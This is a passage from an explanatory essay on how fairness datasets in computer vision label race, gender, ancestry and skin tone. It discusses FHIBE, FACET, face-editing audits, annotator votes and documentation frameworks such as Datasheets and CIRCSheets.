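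However, the law is less rigid than this suggests. The US government has revised its racial categories twice. The UK's Equality Act covers people whom a discriminator wrongly believes to have a protected characteristic. In 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled that "woman" in the Act refers to biological sex, but said a trans woman could still claim sex discrimination if someone treated her worse because they perceived her as a woman. Lawyers bringing such a claim might need to know both her sex as the Act defines it and the sex the discriminator perceived, and a single "gender" column could not record both.

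Legal categories are a reason to ensure that detailed labels can be converted into official ones, but they don't justify collecting only the official ones. The law can also restrict collection. European privacy rules allow companies to process data on race only under strict conditions, and further rules limit inferring race from faces.

### Identity data as a tool of surveillance

Datasets that recorded several identities for each person and updated them over time would reveal far more about people than one-word labels do. Andrus and Villeneuve describe serious risks to individuals and communities from collecting such data, though they don't conclude that nobody should collect it.

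One risk is that data collected for a good purpose will be used for another. In 2019 the US government developed a program called PATTERN to estimate which prisoners might reoffend and to guide their rehabilitation. In March 2020, officials began using it to decide whom to move from prison to home confinement during the pandemic, a purpose nobody had designed it for. Governments can also obtain company data. US immigration authorities bought phone location data and used it to model the movements of undocumented immigrants, including people who had never shared their data.

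Transgender people have particular reason to worry. Hamidi and colleagues describe a face dataset that researchers built by scraping videos of transgender people without their knowledge. Some face recognition researchers have suggested that people might use hormone treatment to evade the technology. A dataset that records the date of every change to a person's gender label is also a list of people who have transitioned. Deleting the old labels would protect them better, but then researchers could not tell which label an earlier audit had used.

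Finer categories also make people easier to identify. In a dataset of 1,000 people, seven races, two genders and nine age bands give 126 combinations, with about eight people in each on average. With 20 ethnic groups, four genders and the same age bands, there are 720 combinations, with fewer than two people in each on average. People in the smallest groups would be the easiest to identify.

An organisation can help protect people's privacy by merging categories until nobody has a unique combination, adding random noise to the results, or doing the calculation on encrypted data. But merging and noise can distort the results, and none of these methods lets people decide what others do with the data. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore also recommend data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages data that people have pooled, and cooperatives, in which the members decide. Under either arrangement,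 people who need money may feel the most pressure to contribute, and companies have little reason to take part unless the law makes them.

Andrus and Villeneuve also warn that whoever holds the data can decide what counts as bias. A company could adjust its product until it looked fair on one measure the company had chosen, without improving it much for the people who supplied the data.

Keeping labels coarse would not prevent all of this, since programs can infer a lot from behaviour. But surveillance remains the best objection to collecting plural labels for everyone. It applies much less to recording how an existing label came about, which reveals nothing new about the person.

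### Replacing racial categories with learned ones

Benthall and Haynes think designers face a dilemma. If a system ignores race, it will learn from an unequal society and reproduce its inequality. If it uses racial categories, even to make its results fairer, it treats those categories as real properties of people and helps keep them in place.

They propose a way out that relies on segregation, which they see as the process that keeps race going. Societies classify people by race, separate them into different neighbourhoods and schools, give the separated groups different opportunities, and then take the unequal results as evidence that the races differ. A program could look for the separation directly:

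1. Describe each person by a set of yes-or-no features related to appearance, class and national origin.
2. Add up the features of everyone in each neighbourhood.
3. Find the combination of features that varies most between neighbourhoods. Statisticians call this the first principal component.
4. Score every person on that combination, and divide people into groups at a chosen cutoff.

A fairness test would then compare these groups instead of races. In a city where darker-skinned tenants with Caribbean parents live in the south and lighter-skinned homeowners live in the north, the program would probably find that division without using the words "Black" or "white". In another country it would find different groups, so nobody would have to apply American categories there. It might even find a segregated group that no law yet recognises. A second version of the method uses friendships instead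 of neighbourhoods.

Hanna and colleagues agree with the diagnosis but reject replacing race. They argue that race is constructed but "still has power", and that researchers have to measure it to see its effects. They add that residential segregation is only one way in which race matters, so groups learned from it may be of little use in studying courts, schools or employers. People would also read the new groups as races, just as many customers of ancestry tests treat their results as race despite geneticists' warnings.

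Hanna and colleagues have the better case against fully replacing racial labels with learned groups. Police in a well-integrated town could still stop Black drivers more often, and groups based on where people live might not show that disparity. The features that vary most between neighbourhoods could also reflect something other than race, such as where students rent. Benthall and Haynes, who had not built or tested the system, anticipate part of this problem. They suggest checking whether the learned groups match people's racial labels, which requires collecting those labels at least once.

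Their method would be hard to apply to most image datasets, because a face scraped from Flickr comes with no data on the person's neighbourhood or friends. They also suggest that information about appearance could come from photographs, which would in effect bring back perceived labels. The method could still be a useful supplement, for example to check whether the usual racial categories hide a segregated group.

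### Why race and sex may not work as switches

Both sides of that dispute want to know how race affects what happens to people. A common method is to ask what would have happened if a person's race or sex had been different and everything else had been the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that this question often makes no sense.

They begin with a well-known case. In the 1970s the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. Within departments the gap vanished, because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. The computer scientist Judea Pearl models the case with two equations:

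D = f(S)

A = g(S, D)

An applicant's sex (S) affects the admission decision (A) directly and also through the department they choose (D). Holding D fixed and switching S from "female" to "male" isolates the direct effect, which Pearl takes to represent intentional discrimination. This is possible only if the model is modular, meaning that each mechanism can change while the others stay the same.

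Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to measuring the effect of being Catholic apart from the Pope, Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection. One Catholic can skip Mass and remain Catholic. But these things are part of what Catholicism is, rather than effects of it. If all Catholics dropped them, "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now, so there would be no separate effect of being Catholic left to measure.

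They say the same about sex as a social status. The expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. A model that equalises men's and women's applications to the mathematics department but leaves "sex" unchanged therefore describes a society in which sex means something else.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use the example of earlobes to answer the objection that bodily sex would remain as a cause. An admissions officer who rejected everyone with attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but the wrong would differ from sexism because nothing else in people's lives depends on their earlobes. Sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the wider pattern of unequal treatment, which the model sets aside.

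The argument depends largely on whether "sex" in such a model refers to a bodily trait or a social position. Someone who thinks it refers to the trait can accept that sexism is worse than prejudice about earlobes and still treat the trait as a separate cause. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not fully defend the constructionist view, so their argument will mostly persuade people who already hold it.

Kohler-Hausmann's *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019) draws a related conclusion about the word "discrimination". It calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and judges an action, as "cruel" does. On this account, showing that an action was discriminatory requires a view about what is fair, and finding a cause is never enough.

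Many researchers try to avoid the problem by studying the *perception* of race, since they can change what an employer believes about an applicant's race but not the race itself. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that the same problem arises with perception. A prosecutor who learns that a suspect is Black may, as part of the same perception, form beliefs about the suspect's income or criminal record. A study that holds these beliefs constant removes some of what it was meant to measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann still think discrimination can be tested, but they want researchers to state what they think race is and what they think fair treatment would be.

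### Editing a face with all else equal

Some audits of computer vision put the idea of a switch into practice by editing a photograph to change the person's apparent race or gender, then comparing a system's outputs for the two versions. *Gender Slopes* (2020) tested commercial image classifiers this way. Its researchers collected 64,500 photographs of people in various occupations and generated more than 300,000 altered versions, which were meant to change gender or race "while maintaining other attributes".

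When a system does worse on photographs of Black women than on photographs of white men, the photographs may also differ in lighting, pose or background. These audits address that problem by comparing two versions of the same photograph, which share most of these features.

The first difficulty is technical, because an edit can change more than the auditor intended. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) tested a smile detector. The test was valid only if the edits did not change how much people appeared to be smiling. The researchers looked at a sample and thought the edits were sound, but left a large test with human viewers for later. They also warned against taking their results to show how one facial attribute causes another. *CounterFace* (2024), which introduces a set of artificial faces with 20 editable attributes, criticises some earlier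 audits for not verifying their edits.

Newer audits check more carefully. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) edits only the face and leaves the hair, clothes and scene unchanged. Across 480 pairs of images, the typical pair differed about eight times as much inside the face as outside it. When OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled some of the pictures, its labels matched the intended race 97.9% of the time and the intended gender every time.

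These checks show that the edits mostly changed only what they were meant to change and that another model classified the faces as intended. They can't show that all else was equal in Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's sense. If the editing program turns a man's face into a woman's and keeps his short hair and tie, the comparison is between a conventionally dressed man and an unconventionally dressed woman. If it changes the hair and clothes too, the system may be reacting to those. The edit also requires a decision about what a Black or an Asian face looks like, so the audit may test a stereotype that the editing program learned.

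In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) accept that race is socially constructed but still defend causal tests. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. Nobody can make an object red without making it a particular shade, such as crimson or scarlet, so redness and crimson can't be set independently. Still, the bird pecks because the object is red. They likewise treat race as a summary of more specific things, such as appearance, ancestry, name and education. Changing race means changing some of these. They place the summary and its parts in two linked models, so neither model has to treat them as separate causes.

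The defence requires causal consistency, which means that different ways of making the same general change must have about the same effect, as crimson and scarlet do for the bird. An auditor can test this by editing a picture in several ways. The invented figures below are for a program that uses photographs to decide which of 100 white women to invite to a job interview.

| What the auditor changes | Women invited |
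|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 |
| The hair, to braids | 59 |
| The face, to look Black | 58 |
| Both | 45 |

The face alone reduces invitations by two and the braids alone by one, but together they reduce invitations by 15. The program treats braids differently on a Black woman, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would expect if race shapes what other features mean. No single number is "the effect of race" here, and Mossé and colleagues would agree that the condition has failed.

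They would also say that the auditor has to make a moral choice. Their example is a hiring experiment in which a male and a female actor give the same answers and both wear make-up and skirts. Although the actors nominally differ only in gender, the experiment compares a conventionally dressed woman with an unconventionally dressed man. Whether that is the right comparison depends on whether employers ought to treat the two alike. For the braids, legislators in California and many other US states have already made this choice by banning discrimination against hairstyles associated with race, so an auditor there has good reason to change the hair as well as the face.

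A simpler defence of edited-face audits doesn't depend on any theory of race. If a program invites a woman to an interview but rejects her when the auditor changes only her skin colour, something is wrong with the program. The auditor can report that result without calling it the effect of race. Finding no difference justifies a much weaker conclusion. In the invented example, an auditor who edited only faces would find a gap of two points and might approve the program, and Black women with braids would keep losing interviews.

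## Alternatives to coarse labels and what each costs

An auditor testing whether a program treats braids differently on a Black woman has to know which people in the test set have braids. A column that contains only "Black" and "white" doesn't record that. Dataset makers have tried several kinds of more detailed label, but all of them have drawbacks. At the least, more categories leave fewer people in each.

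### Asking the people pictured

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony's AI laboratory released in November 2025, has some of the most detailed self-reported labels in computer vision. Xiang and colleagues collected 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Participants submitted pictures of themselves through data companies, signed a consent form and answered questions about themselves.

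The pronoun question has six options: "she/her/hers", "he/him/his", "they/them/theirs", "ze/zir/zirs", "none of the above" and "prefer not to say". People can choose more than one set. Xiang and colleagues did not release gender labels because revealing gender identity or sex at birth can put some people at risk, and anyone who accepts the terms can download the dataset. Many people already share their pronouns openly, but an auditor can't use pronouns to tell a trans man from any other man who uses "he". So FHIBE, unlike the Instagram audit, can't show whether a program works worse for trans men.

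FHIBE also records ancestry instead of race. Participants must name at least one region, such as Africa, and may add subregions, such as Eastern Africa. Xiang and colleagues wanted categories that people in 81 places would understand the same way, which no list of races offers. Some countries also restrict collecting racial data. But ancestry does not show how others treat someone, since a white South African and a Zulu could both choose "Southern Africa".

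Ancestry also depends on how far back people look. *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* (Andrews, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) suggests asking where someone's ancestors, such as their great-grandparents, came from. Robin, the invented person from Trinidad, has mostly Indian and some West African ancestry. Most Indian migrants reached Trinidad between 1845 and 1917, so Robin's great-grandparents could have been born in India or Trinidad. In FHIBE, Robin could choose the Caribbean, Southern Asia and Western Africa together, and the dataset's makers would then count Robin in all three groups.

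### What self-reporting costs

Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, or about $10.75 each, but kept only 10,318 of them. It rejected the rest for problems such as poor quality, faulty paperwork and signs of fraud. Collection therefore cost about $30 per image kept. Quality checks, legal services and a data platform added about $450,000, and 25 staff worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years.

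Self-reporting is realistic for test sets but not for training data on the scale of LAION-400M, whose 400 million images would have cost $4.3 billion at $10.75 each. FHIBE's terms also forbid training on it, except for methods that detect or reduce bias.

According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), participants had to answer two out of three English questions correctly. Residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions, California, Illinois, Texas and Washington were not eligible. Sony probably excluded residents of the four states from this fairness benchmark because those states closely regulate biometric or personal data.

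Nobody can check someone's pronouns or ancestry against a photograph, so the makers accept these answers without verifying them. If someone sends in pictures of somebody else, the "self-reported" label is the sender's guess or a lie. The makers looked for such cases and removed 3,848 images of 1,718 people on suspicion. They then searched online for pictures of 400 of the remaining 2,017 people and found pictures of 14. From this they estimated that about 3.5% of the remaining people were suspicious, give or take 1.7 percentage points. The data companies paid more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people, which also rewarded anyone who pretended to belong to those groups.

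Meta's Casual Conversations has more people than FHIBE but fewer details about them. According to *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021), 3,011 people each recorded about fifteen one-minute videos for the first version and stated their own age and gender. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) notes that they came from five American cities. The second version has 5,567 people. About half of its videos come from Asia and Oceania, and most of the others come from Latin America and the Caribbean. None come from Europe or Africa, whereas 44.7% of FHIBE's images come from Africa.

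Xiang and colleagues point out that people in Casual Conversations mostly face the camera indoors, with only their head and shoulders showing. An auditor could use such videos to test a face detector but not a pedestrian detector. FHIBE has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Its subjects tend to be centered and near the camera, and many programs do better on it than on scraped photographs. Tests on FHIBE may therefore underestimate the error rate of a system used in a crowded street.

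### Scales of skin tone

In Casual Conversations, people reported their own gender, but annotators judged their skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru also used in Gender Shades. This six-type scale from dermatology describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) explain in *Beyond Skin Tone* that the scale originally had four types, all for white people's skin, and that the types for brown and dark skin came later.

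The Fitzpatrick scale classifies skin by how easily it burns, which an annotator cannot see in a photograph. In practice, annotators match the skin to a colour, so their Fitzpatrick labels measure something different. The sociologist Ellis Monk designed a scale for skin colour itself, with ten tones and more variety among the dark ones.

More tones make exact agreement harder. For *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators used Monk's ten-tone scale and followed a ten-page protocol that told them to ignore race and lighting. They chose the same tone in 38.8% of cases, and tones no more than one step apart in 88%. Two people picking evenly at random would do so 10% and 28% of the time. The labels are therefore good enough to compare the three lightest tones with the three darkest, but not tone 5 with tone 6.

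One annotator then labelled all 3,564 people in that dataset. This makes the labels more consistent, but if that annotator tends to see skin as darker than others do, the labels will be too dark across the whole dataset.

Annotators may also disagree because they are judging different things. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) reports that photographers tended to judge the skin as it looked in the picture, while some dermatologists tried to work out the colour of skin the sun had not reached. In FHIBE, people report both their natural skin tone and their apparent tone in each photograph, which separates the two judgements. Even so, agreement between the reported apparent tones and the judgements of Sony's specialists was only about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with more than 0.8 for hair type.

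*Skin Deep* (2023) let annotators mark a range of skin tones, so they could show uncertainty by marking a wide range. Its results suggest that people may agree less when they see a patch of skin without a face, because they have less context. That context may include signs of race. If so, some of the agreement on ordinary portraits comes from annotators recognising a race and picking the tone they associate with it. Skin tone labels were supposed to avoid this reliance on race.

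An instrument can avoid these judgements. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) used a calibrated sensor, held against volunteers' hands and cheekbones, to measure a few square millimetres of skin under standard light. This records the skin's own colour well, but only if the person is there. It doesn't describe what a camera captured, so an auditor studying underexposed faces would also need the skin's apparent tone in the image.

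### Hue as a second dimension

Two people can have equally dark skin and still differ in colour, because one has redder skin and the other yellower. Thong and colleagues measure both properties from the pixels of an image. They first convert each colour into three numbers: *L*\*, its lightness from 0 to 100; *a*\*, which rises from green to red; and *b*\*, which rises from blue to yellow. The hue angle is then

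*h*\* = arctan(*b*\*/*a*\*).

For skin with *a*\* = 15 and *b*\* = 15, the hue angle *h*\* is 45°. If *b*\* rises to 25, the angle is about 59°. Thong and colleagues call skin light if *L*\* is above 60 and yellow if *h*\* is above 55°, so the first example is red and the second is yellow. They applied these thresholds to two well-known face datasets.

| | CelebAMask-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Light and red | 47.0% | 52.8% |
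| Light and yellow | 27.5% | 13.4% |
| Dark and red | 19.3% | 29.1% |
| Dark and yellow | 6.3% | 4.7% |

A third of the faces in FFHQ have dark skin, but fewer than one in 20 have skin that is both dark and yellow. A developer who measured only lightness would miss the second figure and might find the dataset acceptable. Two image generators trained on FFHQ produced faces with dark, yellow skin about as rarely. When Thong and colleagues altered skin colour in photographs, classifiers tended to rate people as more feminine when their skin was lighter and as smiling more when it was redder.

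Measuring pixels removes the annotators' judgement but not the effect of light. A warm lamp makes everyone in the room look yellower, and office portraits could differ in hue from beach photographs even if the same people appeared in both.

### Skin tone and ancestry together

Researchers often use skin tone as a substitute for race or ancestry. FHIBE has both, so its makers could check whether one is enough. They tested programs on eight tasks, such as finding people in a picture, and calculated the gap between groups as

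gap = 1 − (median score of the worst group ÷ median score of the best group).

On average, groups defined by both skin tone and ancestry had much larger gaps than groups defined by only one of them. For example, the face detector RetinaFace had a gap of 0.11 for groups that combined pronouns with either ancestry or skin tone, but 0.33 for groups that combined all three. It performed worst on people of African ancestry with light skin (type II) who use "he", and best on people of Asian ancestry with very light skin (type I) who use "she".

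Xiang and colleagues suggest that programs may have trouble with people whose skin tone is unusual for their ancestry. Lighting could also be a cause. If the labels record apparent tone, an overexposed photograph of a dark-skinned man could be labeled type II, and the overexposure could also make his face hard to detect. Dividing people into more groups also tends to widen the gap between the best and worst results by chance. The dataset's makers left out groups with fewer than ten people when comparing particular groups, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

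The pattern also varies between programs. A second face detector, MTCNN, did best on people of African ancestry with type II skin who use "she", and worst on people of European ancestry with type IV skin who use "he". The evidence is enough to reject skin tone as a stand-in for ancestry, but not to predict which combination of traits a new program will handle badly.

### Opposite results from FACET and FHIBE

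Xiang and colleagues also ran the Faster R-CNN person detector on both FHIBE and Meta's FACET. The scores below are average recall, which rises when the detector finds more people and draws tighter boxes around them.

| Test set | Lightest skin | Darkest skin |
|---|---|---|
| FACET | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| FHIBE | 0.88 | 0.92 |

An auditor using only FACET would conclude that the detector works worse for people with dark skin, while one using only FHIBE would conclude the opposite. FACET's skin labels are annotators' judgements on Monk's scale, and FHIBE's are people's own answers on a six-colour scale. But the FHIBE paper finds that the photographs explain the opposite results better than the labels do.

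Each picture in FHIBE has up to 33 body points marked, such as elbows and knees, with a record of which are visible. The detector did better when more points were visible. Among pictures with many visible points, its results did not differ significantly by skin tone. Most of the difference by skin tone in FHIBE therefore seems to come from pictures in which part of the body is hidden.

Where the pictures came from probably matters too. Pictures from Angola had a median of 30 visible points, compared with 25 for Morocco, and usually showed people closer to the camera. A difference in how people in two countries photograph themselves can look like an effect of skin tone. This explanation is better supported for FHIBE's result than for FACET's, because the researchers did not repeat the analysis on FACET. A real difference may also exist among the clearer pictures but be too small to detect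 in that part of the data.

### Hair, beards and the history of measuring bodies

Labels for other visible traits can show why a program fails on a group. In FHIBE, three face recognition programs did worse on people who use "she". ArcFace, for example, correctly matched two pictures of the same person 87% of the time for people who use "she" and 98% for people who use "he". Xiang and colleagues traced the difference to hairstyles, which varied more among people who use "she". A developer could make the program less sensitive to hair without collecting more women's faces.

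The same approach explained why programs that divide a face into parts, such as eyes and mouth, did worse on older people. Age labels alone would have shown the gap, but not that it came largely from poor results on grey and white facial hair.

Traits can also show where a skin tone gap is largest. In FACET, Gustafson and colleagues found that a person detector scored 78.1 for bald people with light skin and 71.5 for bald people with dark skin. For people with straight hair, the scores were 75.6 and 76.1, so the gap slightly reversed.

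Scientists once collected similar measurements to classify people by race. Around 1900 the anthropologist Felix von Luschan compared people's skin with 36 coloured glass tiles. In 1908 Eugen Fischer, who devised a standard set of hair colours, studied people of mixed descent in what is now Namibia. He opposed mixed marriages and later supported Nazi racial policy.

An auditor can use a list of skin tones, hair types and nose widths to find out what a program gets wrong, but the same list could be used to sort people into types, as von Luschan and Fischer did with such traits. CelebA, a widely used collection of celebrity faces, has labels such as "big lips" and "attractive", which Gustafson and colleagues criticise as subjective and potentially harmful.

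Andrews and colleagues recommend recording skin colour, eye colour, hair type, height and weight, which they describe as objective measures of diversity. "Objective" is too strong for skin tone, because annotators often disagree about it. A safer rule would be to record a trait only if it could plausibly affect the program being tested. For a face detector, that would include a hairstyle that hides the edge of a face, but usually not the width of someone's nose.

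### Keeping the annotators' votes

Suppose ten annotators look at Robin's photograph. Six choose "Latino", three "Middle Eastern" and one "Black". The usual practice is to keep "Latino" and discard the other four votes. Andrews and colleagues object that this treats minority opinions as noise.

One alternative to a single label is to store each label's share of the votes, such as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Gustafson and colleagues did something similar for skin tone in FACET. Three annotators each chose at least two neighbouring tones for a person, and the dataset records how many chose each tone. One guitarist, for example, has one vote for tone 3, two for tone 4, three for tone 5 and one for tone 6.

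Votes can reveal a problem that majority labels hide. The figures below are invented.

| Annotators out of ten who chose "Latino" | People | System errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| 3 to 5 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 6 or 7 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 8 to 10 | 200 | 12 | 6% |

With majority labels, an auditor would find an error rate of 8% for Latino people and about 5% for everyone else. The individual votes show that the error rate is highest for people whom annotators find hard to classify, whether or not the majority labels them Latino. For people whom almost all annotators see as Latino, the error rate is only 6%.

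The counts 6, 3 and 1 are a more accurate record of how strangers see Robin than the single label "Latino", but they do not mean that Robin is 60% Latino.

Votes are also imprecise. If six out of ten annotators choose "Latino", the share among all similar annotators could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. Narrowing that range takes many more annotators. A different pool of annotators, such as one in Port of Spain instead of Los Angeles, could also vote very differently.

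### Placing faces on a continuous scale

Pedro Neto and colleagues, in *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, use a program to rate how strongly each sample represents its group. They ask, "How Asian is my Asian sample?", and argue that a dataset with equal numbers of each group is not balanced if some members represent their group less strongly than others.

They started with BUPT-BalancedFace, which has pictures of about 28,000 people in four equal groups: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They trained a classifier on those labels. For each picture it gives four probabilities, and the average over all of a person's pictures becomes that person's score. Their simplest method then repeats two steps:

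1. Find the group whose members have the lowest average score for their own label.
2. Remove the person with the lowest score from that group.

They trained face recognition programs on the remaining data and compared them with programs trained on random selections of the same size. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| People kept | Selection | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
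| 28,000 | Everyone | 96.67 | 94.88 | 94.22 | 93.38 |
| 24,500 | Random | 96.28 | 94.47 | 93.55 | 93.15 |
| 24,500 | By score | 96.11 | 94.82 | 94.23 | 93.42 |
| 14,000 | Random | 93.82 | 92.10 | 91.08 | 90.00 |
| 14,000 | By score | 92.01 | 91.83 | 92.20 | 90.95 |

Selecting people by score made accuracy more even across groups than selecting them at random. With 24,500 people, accuracy for three of the groups was about the same as with the full dataset. With 14,000 people, accuracy was most even, but it was lower for every group than with the full dataset.

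The idea that some people matter more for training held for only two of the four groups. The researchers reduced one group at a time to 3,500 people. For the African group, accuracy was 92.78% when they kept the highest-scoring people and 89.95% when they kept the lowest-scoring. The difference was smaller for the Indian group, and there was almost no difference for the Asian and Caucasian groups.

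The scores also depend on the coarse labels they are meant to improve on, because the classifier was trained on the original four categories. The researchers acknowledge that a high score means a face is easy to classify, not that it represents its group. In their pictures, ethnic traits become more prominent as they remove more people. The method therefore discards people who don't look typical, much as FairFace's makers discarded faces that annotators could not agree on.

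The test may not reveal any harm from this, because the researchers measured accuracy on RFW, whose makers had already filtered out ambiguous Black and white faces. A program that had become worse at recognising a light-skinned Ethiopian or a dark-skinned Sardinian could still do well on it. A continuous score could help researchers find and include more such people, but this method does the opposite.

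### One person, several values

None of these labels can replace all the others, but a dataset can store several of them. A record for Robin's photograph, taken in March 2026, could look like this.

| What the label records | Value | Source | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | They | Robin | March 2026 |
| Ethnicity, in Robin's own words | Indo-Caribbean | Robin | March 2026 |
| Ancestry | Caribbean, Southern Asia, Western Africa | Robin | March 2026 |
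| Perceived race | Latino 6, Middle Eastern 3, Black 1 | Ten annotators in Los Angeles | April 2026 |
| Perceived gender presentation | Masculine 8, neither 2 | The same ten annotators | April 2026 |
| Natural skin tone | Monk 6 | Robin, using a printed scale | March 2026 |
| Apparent skin tone | Monk 5: 4 votes, Monk 6: 5, Monk 7: 1 | The same ten annotators | April 2026 |
| Hair | Short, wavy | Robin | March 2026 |
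| Lighting | Indoor lamp, from the left | Robin | March 2026 |

Nobody has to choose between Robin's own answer and the annotators' before saving the record.

Robin also needs a way to change the label. Andrews and colleagues recommend labeling each photograph separately, since a person's identity may change after the picture is taken. If Robin starts using "she" in 2028, the label from 2026 may still be right for the old picture, or Robin may feel that "she" was right all along. The dataset's makers can't tell which, so they should let Robin choose whether a new answer applies to earlier pictures. Robin could ask them to delete the annotators' votes but not to correct them, since the votes record what the annotators saw.

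Each change would create a new numbered version of the dataset, and auditors would cite its number. To avoid publishing a history of Robin's gender, the makers could keep old answers out of the public release. Sony already does part of this for FHIBE. When someone withdraws, it aims to act within 30 days, release a version without that person's pictures, and tell users to delete the old version. Hutiri and Hoag note that this cannot undo research or software already based on the pictures.

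### Using the record in an audit

Suppose an auditor uses 1,000 such records to test a program that unlocks office doors by recognising faces. The table below groups invented results by people's pronouns. Its last column shows a 95% interval, the range of true error rates that fit the data reasonably well.

| Pronouns | People | Errors | Error rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 3.4% to 7.3% |
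| He | 488 | 20 | 4.1% | 2.7% to 6.2% |
| They | 12 | 2 | 16.7% | 4.7% to 44.8% |

The program may work much worse for people who use "they", or about as well as it does for everyone else. If the auditor then looks only at those whom most annotators saw as Latino, perhaps three people remain, too few for the error rate to mean much. The auditor would learn more by examining the two failures. If Robin is one of them and the apparent skin tone and lighting suggest a badly lit face, the auditor can test the program on other badly lit faces, of which there may be hundreds.

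FHIBE has the same difficulty. Combining pronouns, age group, ancestry subregion and skin tone produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. Since the main participants supplied about six images each on average, nine images may show only one or two people. Even when grouped by ancestry alone, FHIBE's face recognition test includes only 11 people of Oceanian ancestry. ArcFace scored 0.72 for them and at least 0.92 for every other region, but the uncertainty in the Oceanian score was 0.23.

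Small groups also make false alarms likely. If a program fails on 10% of people regardless of who they are, and an auditor divides 500 people into 50 groups of ten, about 17 groups will probably have no errors by chance alone, and three or four will have an error rate of 30% or more. An auditor who reports only the best and worst groups will then probably find a gap of at least 30 points, even though the program is equally likely to fail on anyone.

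Gustafson and colleagues describe a trade-off between representing more people and having enough people in each group for statistics. One remedy is to merge groups for a particular test. Merging "they" with "she" would give a more precise number, but it would no longer be specific to people who use "they".

The other remedy is to recruit more people. An auditor needs about 140 people in a group to measure an error rate of around 10% to within five percentage points. Collecting FHIBE cost roughly $156 for each person in the finished dataset, so 140 people would cost about $22,000. The price would probably be higher for the smallest groups, since data companies pay more for people who are hard to find.

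## How to document labels that people did not give themselves

Few projects can pay for self-reported labels, and the makers of scraped datasets usually can't contact the people in them. They can still explain where their labels came from, but most haven't.

For their 2020 survey of 92 face databases, Scheuerman and colleagues read the papers, websites and slides that came with each one. Thirty-four databases had no information on race or gender, and 25 came with only overall figures, such as the percentage of women. The other 33 had a gender label on every image, and 15 of them had a race label as well.

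| What the makers explained | Race labels | Gender labels |
|---|---|---|
| How they assigned the labels | 3 | 2 |
| How they assigned the labels and where the categories came from | 3 | 2 |
| Neither | 9 | 29 |
| Total | 15 | 33 |

Almost any explanation met the standard. Dataset makers may have explained gender labels less often because "male" and "female" seemed too obvious to need it. Yet they often described lighting, image quality and camera angles at length.

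Some of the unexplained categories are odd. The Radboud Faces Database has two races, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". PubFig, a collection of public figures, has the labels "male" and "attractive woman" but not "female" or "attractive man". MS-Celeb-1M, the source of the pictures in RFW, listed "Caucasian", "Mongoloid" and "Negroid" as all the world's major races.

MORPH, a set of face photographs from public records, is one of the better documented cases. In it, 33 people had different race labels in different pictures. In a 2017 report on cleaning the data, Garrett Bingham and Ben Yip explained how they dealt with this "inconsistent race". For some people, they used the race that appeared on at least half of the person's pictures. For others, they looked through the pictures and chose a race only if their team broadly agreed. When they found the race hard to guess, for instance because the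 person was of mixed race, they labeled all of that person's pictures "Other".

These rules have faults. The first rule can't settle an even split, and "Other" means that the team could not decide, not that the person belongs to another group. The corrections also erased a record of how differently people had classified the same person. But because Bingham and Yip wrote the rules down, a researcher who disagrees with the rules can leave those 33 people out, which users of most of the other databases cannot do.

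The survey covers databases that appeared in research papers between 2014 and 2019, so it can't show whether newer ones are better.

### What the documentation frameworks cover

*Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes that datasets come with datasheets, as electronic components do. A dataset's makers answer questions about why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what it should be used for and who maintains it. They also explain how they identified groups, such as by age or gender, and whether the people pictured consented and can withdraw. But a maker could answer the question about groups with "crowdworkers labelled gender", which leaves out nearly everything a user needs to know.

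*CrowdWorkSheets*, which Mark Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, fills part of this gap by focusing on annotators. Dataset makers use it to explain which parts of the task are subjective, whose perspectives they wanted, what they paid annotators and how they handled disagreement.

Mickel designed CIRCSheets in 2024 to document racial categories. Its 25 questions cover five topics: the categories, how people are assigned to them, the cultural context, multiracial people and ethnic groups that include several races, and the dataset makers' knowledge and background. One question is whether ethnicity takes priority over race, which determines whether a Black Dominican counts as Black or Latino. Another is whether anyone will use the data in a different country. Mickel gives the example of a dataset from Australia, where "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people. An American using it without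 knowing this would misread the results for that group.

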